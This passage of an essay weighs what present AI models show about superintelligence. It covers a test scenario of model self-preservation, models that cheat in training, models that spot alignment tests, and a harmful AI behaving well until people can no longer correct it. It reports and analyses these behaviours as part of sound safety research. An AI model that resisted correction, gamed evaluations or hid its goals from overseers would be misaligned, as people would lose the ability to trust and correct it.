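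Anthropic's scenario fits the claim that most goals give a machine a reason to preserve itself, but it is weak evidence about what models would do outside a test, since a model may act differently when it treats a situation as fictional. Greenblatt's examples won't settle the matter either, because both sides predict that the present failures will disappear. Greenblatt expects them to be solved soon, though not the later ones. El Louadi can fairly say that lethal misalignment had still not been observed, but no one should have expected to observe it in systems too weak to cause it. He is also still right that no one has seen an AI improve itself repeatedly without human help.

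### From present systems to stronger ones

Barnett and colleagues expect evidence from present AIs to apply to superintelligent ones because AI will pass through many intermediate stages. They compare an AI at such a stage to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but not powerful enough to take over the world. While AIs are at that level, they argue, engineers can find and fix problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the fixes must already work when an AI first becomes able to defeat us, because no one will be able to correct a failure after that.

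Gradual progress helps only if problems show up early. An AI with harmful goals that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it, so its earlier good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards. Aliens who hide raise the same difficulty, but researchers can examine an AI's inner workings. They can also train models with known harmful goals to find out whether their tests detect those goals.

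Ordinary tests of behaviour may be getting less informative. In November 2026 Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and reported in METR's *Notes* that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by detecting that a situation looked fake or that a task was a trap. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of having harmful goals, and a harmless model passes an alignment test 99 percent of the time. If a harmful model would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the probability of harmful goals to about 2 percent. If a harmful model would pass 90 percent of the time because it usually recognises the test, a pass lowers the probability only to about 19 percent.

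Some conclusions about current models are more likely than others to hold for superintelligent ones. If a training method often produces models that cheat, later models trained the same way will probably cheat too. How a model behaves when it can't escape human control is a much poorer guide to how it would behave if it could. Researchers can partly check such inferences by using each generation of models to predict the next, but so far people have been able to correct every generation, so these checks haven't covered models that could escape control.

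### Counting successes in a young field

Dawid's method doesn't exclude superintelligence, since claims about it have testable consequences, but its three arguments give little help. Optimists make a meta-inductive argument from the record of technology, which people have usually made safer by trial and error. The conclusion depends on which cases count as similar. Aeroplanes and electricity don't make plans, and the one time a more intelligent species appeared among less intelligent ones, when humans evolved, many of the others fared badly. The record also has a selection effect, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. Smaller disasters and near misses are better evidence because people survive to record them.

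The theorists' record is short and mixed. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily companies would get them to act friendly. But pessimists took very capable AI seriously when many experts did not. Someone who read only about one side's successes could come to believe that side.

A no-alternatives argument for pessimism would start from the fact that no one has found a reliable way to align a superintelligence. This makes it more likely that no workable way exists, but perhaps only slightly, because the problem may simply be hard and researchers have had no superintelligence to practise on. For similar reasons, the failure to find a fundamental obstacle to building one may be only weak evidence that there is none. Pessimists can also claim an unexpected explanation, since a theory they developed before language models existed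 accounts for some of the ways those models misbehave. But this argument is weak, as it is for modified gravity, because a well-developed rival explanation, imitation of human writing, accounts for much of the same behaviour.

Expert opinion doesn't make up for the lack of observations. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, surveyed AI researchers put the probability of human extinction from AI at 14 percent on average, but individual answers run from zero to near certainty. The paper compares them to cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the risk of heart failure at anything from 0.1 to 99 percent. The spread is a good reason not to treat the average as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the question is unscientific. Cardiologists have seen the outcomes of many earlier patients, so we would expect them to agree more closely than AI researchers, who have no such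 cases.

Optimists and pessimists about superintelligent machines do have an advantage over string theorists, because new models arrive every few months. The CRUX study recorded its predictions before it was run. If both camps did the same for each new model, giving probabilities for what it would be able to do and how it would misbehave, they could have a useful record within a few years. But none of those forecasts would yet concern a machine that people could no longer correct.
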